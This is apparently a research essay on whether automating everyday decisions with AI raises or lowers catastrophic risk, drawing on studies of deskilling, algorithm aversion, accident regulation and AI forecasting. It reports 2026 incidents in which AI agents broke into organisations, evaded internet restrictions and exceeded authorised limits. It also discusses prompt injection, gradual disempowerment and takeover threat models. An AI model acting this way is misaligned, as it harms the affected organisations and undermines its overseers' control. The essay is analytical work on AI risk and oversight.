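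A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across, so their figures can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

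| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases for either group. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. When the Polish doctors did badly without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether.

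Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement could have hidden a loss. Two of them performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other research on doctors gives little support for lasting skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved with practice over such a long period.

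There is even less evidence about everyday judgment. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they can't show what happens to people's own reasoning over months. De Jong also warns that if designers add prompts to make users think before accepting an answer, people may start to respond to the prompts automatically or stop reflecting without them.

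Losing the staff and equipment needed to operate without AI could be more serious than losing skills, and could take longer to reverse. Most people could probably still choose a dentist without AI by asking a neighbour. But if every practice in town had dismissed its receptionist and disconnected its phone, patients would have trouble booking an appointment when the AI agents stopped working. A government could reduce the danger by requiring essential services to keep a way of operating without AI and to practise using it.

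### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues mainly argue that people could lose control of society gradually, even if no AI deceives anyone or seizes power and each system does roughly what its owner asks.

They begin with the reasons that economies and governments serve people. One is that people deliberately control them, for example by voting, striking and boycotting. Another, which they consider more important, is that these institutions can't work without people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee for ordinary people because they have wages to spend on it. Governments likewise need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators can't ignore them completely.

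If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Competition keeps the process going among countries as well as companies, since a country that insists on human decisions may fall behind its rivals.

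The obvious remedies can create new problems. If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, weakening attempts to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might at first become richer while losing influence, and later struggle to afford land, energy and even food. Eventually, they might be unable to regain control.

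Sharma and colleagues suggest how the process could begin before AI replaces workers entirely. People would first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but let the AI's values shape their work, the work could drift away from what people want even though people still do it.

The loss in this argument would count as a catastrophe only if it lasted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. People who delegate decisions often keep the power to change the rules or take the authority back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. The woman looking for a dentist doesn't need to oversee her agent's search if she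 can tell when the agent has served her badly and can easily switch to another.

The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people would have time to respond if they lost influence gradually, whereas a takeover might be too far advanced to stop by the time anyone noticed it. With a gradual loss, people could study the problem as it developed and use powerful AI to help solve it. If everyone stood to lose, everyone would have a strong reason to act. According to the post, it is much more plausible that some people would keep their power while others lost it.

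The British monarchy shows that formal authority can outlast real power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But English kings noticed they were losing power, and some fought to keep it. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. If people fought as hard against losing influence to AI, they might stop the process, or it might end in something closer to an ordinary takeover.

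The objection is strong while people's votes, money and jobs still give them influence. It weakens the longer they wait, because they lose the influence they would need to resist. People who profit from AI might also prefer to put off the problem even if they fully understand it, so having more time helps only if enough people use it to act.

Automating household decisions would contribute much less to this process than automating jobs would. If the woman's agent finds her a good dentist at a fair price, dentists still have a reason to treat their patients well. But if the agent had 100 million users, dentists might care more about getting its recommendation than about pleasing patients, and whoever controlled its recommendations could put a practice out of business. Even then, the woman would still have her salary and her vote. She would be in a much weaker position if AI had also taken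 her job and the government no longer needed her taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring such changes as they happen, for example by tracking how much AI spends without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions it makes. Agents made so few purchases in late 2026 that humans still controlled the vast majority of consumer spending. But consumer spending doesn't measure decisions inside companies, where AI could displace far more human influence.

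## Does experience with AI make people and institutions more careful?

People often stop relying on an AI after watching it make mistakes, at least when the mistakes are obvious and there is an easy alternative. Institutions can learn from failures too. In 2026 the leading AI companies paused some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. But the pauses mainly covered the companies' own training and testing, and some lasted only weeks, while customers kept giving agents more authority.

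### The case for practising on weak systems

The strongest form of the counter-argument is that society will have to find out how AI fails at some point, and it is better to learn early from a shopping agent that buys the wrong coat than later from a system that can resist correction. If people automate very little before AGI arrives, they may get their first hard lessons from the most dangerous system.

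Widespread use also exposes faults that laboratory testing would miss. If a flaw appears once in a million decisions, testers who check 1,000 decisions a day would need almost three years, on average, to see it once. In a service that makes 10 million decisions a day, it would appear about ten times a day. Criminals will also attack a public service with tricks its testers never thought of.

OpenAI has long made a similar argument for releasing its models in stages. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He argued that a gradual transition would let the public and governments see the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves, and give them time to adapt and write rules. OpenAI also makes money from releasing models, so it would have a reason to make this argument even if it were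 weak.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think society could then control AI much as it controls other technologies, through audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access. They also want governments to make society more resilient to unforeseen failures.

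Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on adoption being slow enough for the controls to keep up. If AGI is 40 years away, people could automate most everyday decisions before it arrives and still have time to develop the controls. If it is five years away, people would have to automate those decisions much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### People who watched an algorithm make mistakes

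The best-known evidence that failures make people wary predates chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's.

In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They used facts about real past applicants, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before choosing between their own predictions and the model's, three randomly assigned groups went through 15 practice cases and learned the true result each time. One group saw its own predictions, one saw the model's and one saw both. A fourth group had no practice.

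Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more cases. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. The model's predictions would have earned them an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

A larger study used the same design with 1,036 people online, who predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. The counts in *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, which reanalyse the original data, give these results:

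| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model for students | Chose the model for airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 54% |
| Their own results | 63% | 60% |
| The model's results | 26% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 42% |

Seeing the model's results reduced the share of participants who chose it by about 40 percentage points in the student study and 14 in the airline study. The smaller figure is more reliable because it comes from the larger sample and because, according to *Replication report resources*, Jung and Seiter found an effect of similar size when they repeated the airline study in 2021.

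People turned away from the model even though its errors in the airline study were about half as large as their own. In another study, participants choosing between the model and a stranger were also less likely to pick the model after seeing its results. Seeing a person make mistakes, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the share who chose the person.

This supports the counter-argument's claim that failures lower trust, and shows that people act on their lower trust. But the counter-argument depends on people becoming wary of dangerous systems, and these participants became wary of the better forecaster. Indiscriminate distrust could still reduce risk, because a system that nobody uses gets no access. Such distrust is unlikely to last in a business, though, since a firm that rejects the better forecaster keeps losing money and has a reason to reconsider.

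Some of the distrust arose because people had expected too much. In the airline study, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could do so for only about six. Those who had watched it still expected about 15. The rule that Biswas and colleagues used implies that once users expect a certain number of mistakes, seeing that many will no longer make them more careful.

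Rejecting the model also took participants no extra effort, because they had to make their own predictions either way. A programmer with twice as much code to review can't reject her AI tools so easily. When Dietvorst and colleagues made the target easier to hit, participants felt surer of their own predictions and fewer chose the model. People who have let software decide for years may have less confidence in their own judgment, so they might be less likely to stop using it after the same mistake.

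### People who prefer an algorithm's advice

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

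weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's.

The two findings are consistent because Logg and colleagues did not show participants the algorithm making mistakes. They point out that most people in Dietvorst's comparison groups, who had not seen the model perform either, also chose it. Jones found the same pattern in experiments with chatbots, whose advice people readily followed until they learned it was bad. People who start out trusting an algorithm may become more careful after it fails, but only if they learn of the failure.

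People's reactions also depend on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies, covering more than 82,000 reactions, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment. They tend to welcome it for detecting fraud but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

A preference for human advice should protect some of the choices on Gooen's list, but it does little to protect people who turn to a chatbot because they can't reach or afford a professional.

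Average resistance to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers responded less favourably to AI than to the alternative by about a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.21). If responses are normally distributed, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than one to the alternative about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. Zehnle et al. also describe this resistance as "rapidly evolving", so experiments from 2015 may be a poor guide to how people will react to AI in 2030.

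### Mistakes that people can spot

If people learn only from failures they can see, the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments, including one with a language model. People avoided algorithms more after "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise, than after equally wrong ones that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, people avoided a human adviser in much the same way after a blatant mistake.

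This is a problem for the counter-argument, because developers will probably first fix the blatant mistakes that embarrass them, such as adding up a restaurant bill wrongly. A subtler mistake, such as recommending a slightly unsuitable pension, may never embarrass them. As AI improves, ordinary users could find its remaining mistakes harder to notice, and they would then become less careful even if some of those mistakes were serious.

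People may also distrust good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice 45.1% of the time, and people at West Point, the US Army's military academy, failed to follow it 44.4% of the time. A user who rejects good advice this often may look cautious but be no better at stopping a harmful action.

### Accidents that changed the rules

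Institutions, unlike individual users, can investigate a failure and impose a remedy on everybody. Commercial aviation is the best example. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated that about one in 350,000 passenger boardings ended in death between 1968 and 1977, compared with about one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and navigation explain some of the improvement, but investigators have also spent decades recovering flight recorders, finding causes and getting airlines to change their procedures.

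The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows that a regulator can act quickly on decision automation too. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. It considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to a crash. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

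California did this without banning robotaxis. Waymo, a competitor, kept its permits and expanded. Companies that wanted to stay in business could see what might happen to them after a serious accident, particularly if they were not open about it.

The regulator had several advantages that would be missing in many cases involving AI agents. The accident happened on a public street, the car's cameras recorded it, and everyone knew whose car it was. Cruise also needed a permit that the state could take away, whereas an American company can sell an agent that shops or answers email without a comparable permit.

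Even in aviation, people do not always learn from the first warning. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused automatic software to push its nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but let the 737 MAX keep flying. The agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, the same software contributed to a second crash, in Ethiopia, which killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, and it did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

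The regulator already had a great deal of information after the first crash, but it didn't accept the cost of grounding a profitable aircraft until after the second. A society facing a much more dangerous technology might not be able to correct its mistake after a first disaster.

### Security spending after a breach

Another part of the counter-argument is that failures make organisations spend more on security, which clearly happens in some cases. In 2014, hackers stole the contact details of 76 million households from JPMorgan Chase, which was spending about $250 million a year on computer security. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that this spending would probably double within five years.

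Many other organisations do not plan to spend more on security, even after a breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that 49% of the 600 breached organisations it studied planned to increase their security investment, down from 63% a year earlier. These figures measure plans rather than actual spending, and some of the organisations may already have had good security. IBM sells security services, so it had no obvious reason to understate the figure.

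Money spent after a breach may also achieve less than money spent before one. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures later than those that invested in response to one. The benefit of investing early was smaller when outside pressure had forced the investment. The study could not randomly assign organisations to invest early, and those that did may have had better managers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a larger budget after an incident automatically makes a company safe.

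The most relevant spending would limit what AI systems can access. In IBM's survey, 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they had lacked proper controls on access to AI. This suggests that by 2025 companies had connected AI to their systems faster than they had learned to restrict it, despite decades of experience with ordinary hackers. The survey doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches, because many organisations without breaches may have lacked them too.

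A company will usually spend only enough to protect itself. Suppose a security measure costs $2 million and would prevent an expected $1 million of losses to the company and $9 million to other people. Society would gain from the measure, but the company would lose $1 million by paying for it. Learning about the danger would not change that. The company would have to be made liable for the other losses or required to take the precaution.

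### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down somewhat in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (all 2026) describe the first responses. OpenAI announced a much broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around its restrictions on internet access.

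| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

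OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Companies competing for customers don't shelve a release lightly, so this is good evidence that an alarming failure can lead to restraint even when no law requires it.

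OpenAI had become more careful, but its restraint was limited and its precautions still weren't good enough. It resumed its largest run on 28 August and, six days later, began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk. It did restrict the model's most dangerous abilities. But the agent that got around the internet restrictions did so on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls.

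In February, before that summer's incidents came to light, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would not necessarily pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Its later pause shows that it could still stop voluntarily. But companies can drop precautions before anyone needs them, as Anthropic did here, and the counter-argument holds only if this can be ruled out.

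Governments mostly asked for promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody could enforce in court. Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which could help them learn from each other's failures. American regulators were also investigating the big AI companies, but Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that they had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted the investigations.

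While the companies restricted their own experiments, they kept making it easier for customers to delegate. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on 14 August, about two weeks after it disclosed the three break-ins. OpenAI introduced its dots within about a week of announcing its broadest pause. Both products have safeguards, but the authority that St. Jules was worried about continued to spread despite the companies' new caution.

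These events are also weaker support for the counter-argument than they seem, because the failures happened mainly in training and testing. The companies would probably have learned the same lessons even if no household had used an agent to order groceries. The events show that companies can learn from failures, but the counter-argument depends on failures that come from everyday automation.

### Would people act on a warning?

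Some researchers doubt that even dramatic incidents will produce enough caution. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two people who were working for the researchers and ignored it.

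Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that nothing would do this for AGI. After each new achievement, a respectable person could still say that AGI was far away, and many people would wait for others to react first.

He was writing about signs that AGI is close, not accidents, but people could respond to an accident in the same way. The events of autumn 2026 are some evidence against him. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Once rival executives have said this openly, an employee or a politician risks less embarrassment by repeating it. But Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Trump opposed one.

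Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a different objection in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He argued that COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, should have prompted governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, whether or not such research had caused the pandemic. They had not banned it, so he saw little reason to expect them to manage the harder task of controlling AI after a smaller disaster.

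The example is powerful, but it doesn't match the AI case perfectly. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, so opponents of the research could not point to a proven accident, whereas nobody disputes whose agents attacked Hugging Face. Governments can also respond late. Trump did not order a pause in federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until May 2025, five years after the pandemic began. That delay might be tolerable for slow-moving risks, but it would make the response useless if AI became much more capable within a year or two of a warning.

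Soares's argument also doesn't show that incidents have no effect. A warning that doesn't produce an international ban might still lead a bank to separate its payment system from its AI agents. Such precautions wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, but they would reduce what it could reach through permissions granted for everyday decisions.

### When risky shortcuts become normal

Experience can make people less careful when they take risks and nothing bad happens. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster that killed seven astronauts in January 1986.

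Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had damaged one. They had not designed the seals to tolerate this, but the shuttle had returned safely. When similar damage appeared on later flights, they analysed it and came to treat it as an acceptable risk. They changed their idea of what was normal in small steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. Vaughan did not think they were reckless or breaking the rules.

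The *Challenger* disaster happened on the 25th shuttle flight. By the method an earlier section used for clean records, 24 flights without a disaster could rule out only failure rates above about 12%, but they felt like much stronger evidence. There were also many warnings during those flights, but people treated each damaged seal as proof that the shuttle could survive damage.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Agents can obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email, and developers know they can't yet reliably prevent this. Rehberger argues that companies still let agents act on web pages and emails because no disaster has followed, and that they mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security.

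This could explain why, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, knowing about security problems with agents did not make developers careful. They may never have suffered any harm themselves.

Some shortcuts are reasonable, however, and don't count as normalised deviance. A programmer who turns off an agent's permission requests on a computer with no valuable data may have judged the risk correctly. But she may keep them off when she moves to a computer that holds customers' records, because turning them off has never caused her trouble.

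Everyday automation produces an enormous number of minor failures that people could learn from. But after surviving thousands of them, people may come to see such failures as normal and conclude that AI's failures are always small.

### What makes a failure useful

People can learn from a failure only if they know about it. The researchers showed Dietvorst's participants every error, but Anthropic took until July to disclose break-ins that dated back to April. In aviation, people learn from near misses as well as crashes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own near misses to NASA in confidence, and they generally avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Companies that run AI agents could share near misses in a similar way, but they may hesitate if rivals or lawyers could use the reports against them.

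People must also be able to trace the failure to its cause. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out. Tracing would be harder if a thousand households' agents had each made one odd payment. A bank would need records of which payments came from agents and which model each agent used. Without them, it might blame its customers and never suspect the model.

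Society can learn usefully from a failure only if it can recover from it. Recovering from most everyday mistakes is easy, which is why they are attractive to practise on. Recovery becomes harder as agents gain access and people lose the means to do without them. Society might learn from a flaw with little harm while 1,000 people use an agent, but the same flaw could be disastrous once 100 million do.

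Finally, the failure has to resemble the later danger. A shopper whose AI agent orders the wrong coat learns to check the size, and perhaps to set a spending limit. The limit would also restrict a hostile system that took over the agent. But the shopper learns nothing from the mistake about whether a more capable model would behave well only until it was strong enough to misbehave.

A failure must meet all four conditions to be of much use. If a typical incident had a 70% chance of meeting each one independently, it would have only a 24% chance of meeting them all (0.7^4). One good lesson can still change a whole industry, as Cruise's accident helped to do. But everyday failures tend to be survivable and unlike the later danger, while the attack on Hugging Face was much more like it and came from a company's tests. A government that wanted caution without the extra exposure could therefore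 learn a good deal before millions of people connected an agent to their bank accounts, by requiring companies to run realistic tests in secure conditions and publish what went wrong.

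## Could better everyday decisions lower the risk?

Better decisions could make an AI catastrophe less likely, but the decisions of governments and AI developers matter more than everyday choices such as which dentist to see. AI has become good at some kinds of forecasting that could help governments and developers. There is much less evidence that it helps people judge the questions a plan for AGI would raise, or that the people in charge would act on better advice.

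### Gooen's reply, step by step

Gooen replied to St. Jules that automating decisions looks a lot like being able to "think faster and better". He imagined that people would first use software and early AI to become wiser, then use that wisdom to find a safe plan for AGI, such as building it very slowly or delaying it indefinitely. He also hoped that worrying less about choices like which dentist to use would free him to worry more about global problems that technology can't simply solve.

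His reply depends on five claims:

1. Automation saves people time and attention on everyday decisions.
2. They spend some of what they save on larger questions, such as what to do about AGI.
3. AI also improves their judgment on those questions.
4. The improvement reaches the people who decide how to build and govern AI.
5. Those people use it to choose a safer plan.

The last three claims could be true even if the first two were false, because a minister could get better advice about AI without automating everyday decisions such as which dentist to use.

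### Where the spare time would go

Gooen had about 10,000 decisions a year in mind. If software saved one minute on each, a person would gain about 167 hours a year, or roughly four working weeks. People could use that time to learn a good deal about AI policy, or they could spend it on television, overtime or their children. There seems to be no direct evidence of which they would choose.

A small share could still matter. If one adult in 1,000 spent the time on AI policy, a country with 100 million adults would gain the equivalent of more than 8,000 people working on it full time.

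Gooen pointed out that many people lack the time to learn enough to make decent political decisions, and he referred readers to *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a 2007 book by the economist Bryan Caplan. But Caplan mainly blames a lack of incentive. One vote almost never decides an election, so holding a mistaken belief about trade or taxes does a voter almost no personal harm. Someone who gained four weeks a year would still have little personal reason to study AI regulation.

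### Do decision aids improve important decisions?

Some of the best recent tests come from medicine. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI adviser between April and July 2025. Clinical officers treat patients after completing a three-year diploma. The AI read their notes as they typed and offered advice, which they could ignore.

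The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of those whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations found that officers with the AI recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often, but the AI did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI.

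The officers also often failed to follow good advice fully. Experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 urgent warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed the advice in only about 20% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57%.

People without medical training may benefit even less. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. That was worse than the control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

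In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Users also failed to pick out the AI's correct suggestions. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing information.

Across a wider range of tasks, AI tends to help. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that combined 106 experiments, mostly with older systems. People with AI did better than people alone by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (*g* = 0.64). But they did somewhat worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

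The first result supports Gooen, whose argument only requires AI to improve on what people would decide without it. The second could lead organisations to let AI make decisions instead of just advising on them. NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports that in a study of business forecasting, teams of people and AI did no better than the best AI alone, and warns of an "augmentation trap" in which human oversight makes AI's decisions worse. A firm that believed this might remove human oversight, which is one of the checks on a dangerous later system.

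Removing people would also waste what they know. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and AI on 3,957 judgments relevant to safety. AI alone was right 65.3% of the time. Groups of people working without AI were right in another 12.7% of cases, where the AI was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78%. None of the methods tested consistently achieved this gain, and people who had AI assistance corrected fewer of its mistakes.

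People can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a minister thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She then reads a favourable test report, which would be four times as likely if the model were safe as if it were unsafe. She should now be 80% sure the model is safe. Her AI adviser has read the same report and tells her the model is probably safe. If she treats this as separate evidence of equal strength, she will be 94% sure, although she has learned nothing new.

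*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this mistake can make a weak AI adviser worse than no adviser. In the model, when the person and the AI share most of their information, it is always better to let one of them decide alone than to combine the two.

### What AI forecasters can do

Any plan for AGI depends on forecasts, and AI has become much better at making them. In a trial with 991 participants, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) found that people forecast more accurately with access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo than with access to an older model. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) puts the improvement at 23%.

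By July 2026, some AI systems could compete with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the leading system and superforecasters on its benchmark (*p* = 0.41), though this doesn't prove that the two are equally accurate. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on newer questions.

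In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep updating their answers, whereas those on ForecastBench worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute. But its more serious objection is that AI systems may be copying the odds from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

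ForecastBench shows its entrants the market's odds for some questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, beat those odds by more than chance could explain. An AI that mostly repeated market odds would be little help in judging an AGI safety plan, because no market could give reliable odds on whether the plan would work.

A government would also need to know what would happen if, for example, it paused AI training for a year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. Experts expect gradual improvement. Nobody knows yet how well AI forecasts decades ahead, since researchers can't wait that long to score the forecasts.

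Progress in AI has been unusually hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Astral Codex Ten counts that forecast among many that were too low. AI that is excellent at predicting elections could therefore still be a poor guide to AGI.

### Who would get the better advice?

Excellent forecasts would help only if the right people used them. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers so far, the co-founder of one forecasting company says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government, so public officials may already be getting some of the benefit. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, suggests that making accurate forecasts may now be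 easier than working out how to use them.

AI developers are especially well placed to benefit, because many of their staff are programmers, who already use AI agents heavily. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also predicts that as AI takes over more research, whoever can spend the most on computing power will be able to build the best reasoning tools. Gooen conceded that it would be a problem if AI companies thought faster and better without realising how important safety is.

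Suppose developers need eight years to build AGI and governments need six to agree on how to control it. If AI doubles the developers' speed but takes only one year off the negotiations, AGI arrives after four years and the agreement after five. The agreement now comes a year after AGI instead of two years before it, even though both groups have become faster.

Better thinking could prevent a catastrophe if it persuaded developers to slow down. But a developer who fully understands the danger may still press on because it expects its rivals to do so. AI might help by making agreements easier to check. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, to which Forethought contributed, proposes trusted AI systems that could monitor whether rivals were keeping a deal without revealing the rivals' secrets. Such monitoring could make a slowdown possible even if nobody's forecasts improved.

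### Does it matter which change comes first?

Forethought, which researches how society could handle advanced AI, gives a more detailed version of Gooen's hope in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). The paper argues that early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have when later changes arrive, so people should prepare differently depending on which changes come first.

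It describes several possible paths. On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find out what is true and make decisions before AGI exists. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has little effect on society until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced systems.

| | Epistemics first | Silent intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Society before AGI | AI is part of how people find information, decide and coordinate | Much as it is today |
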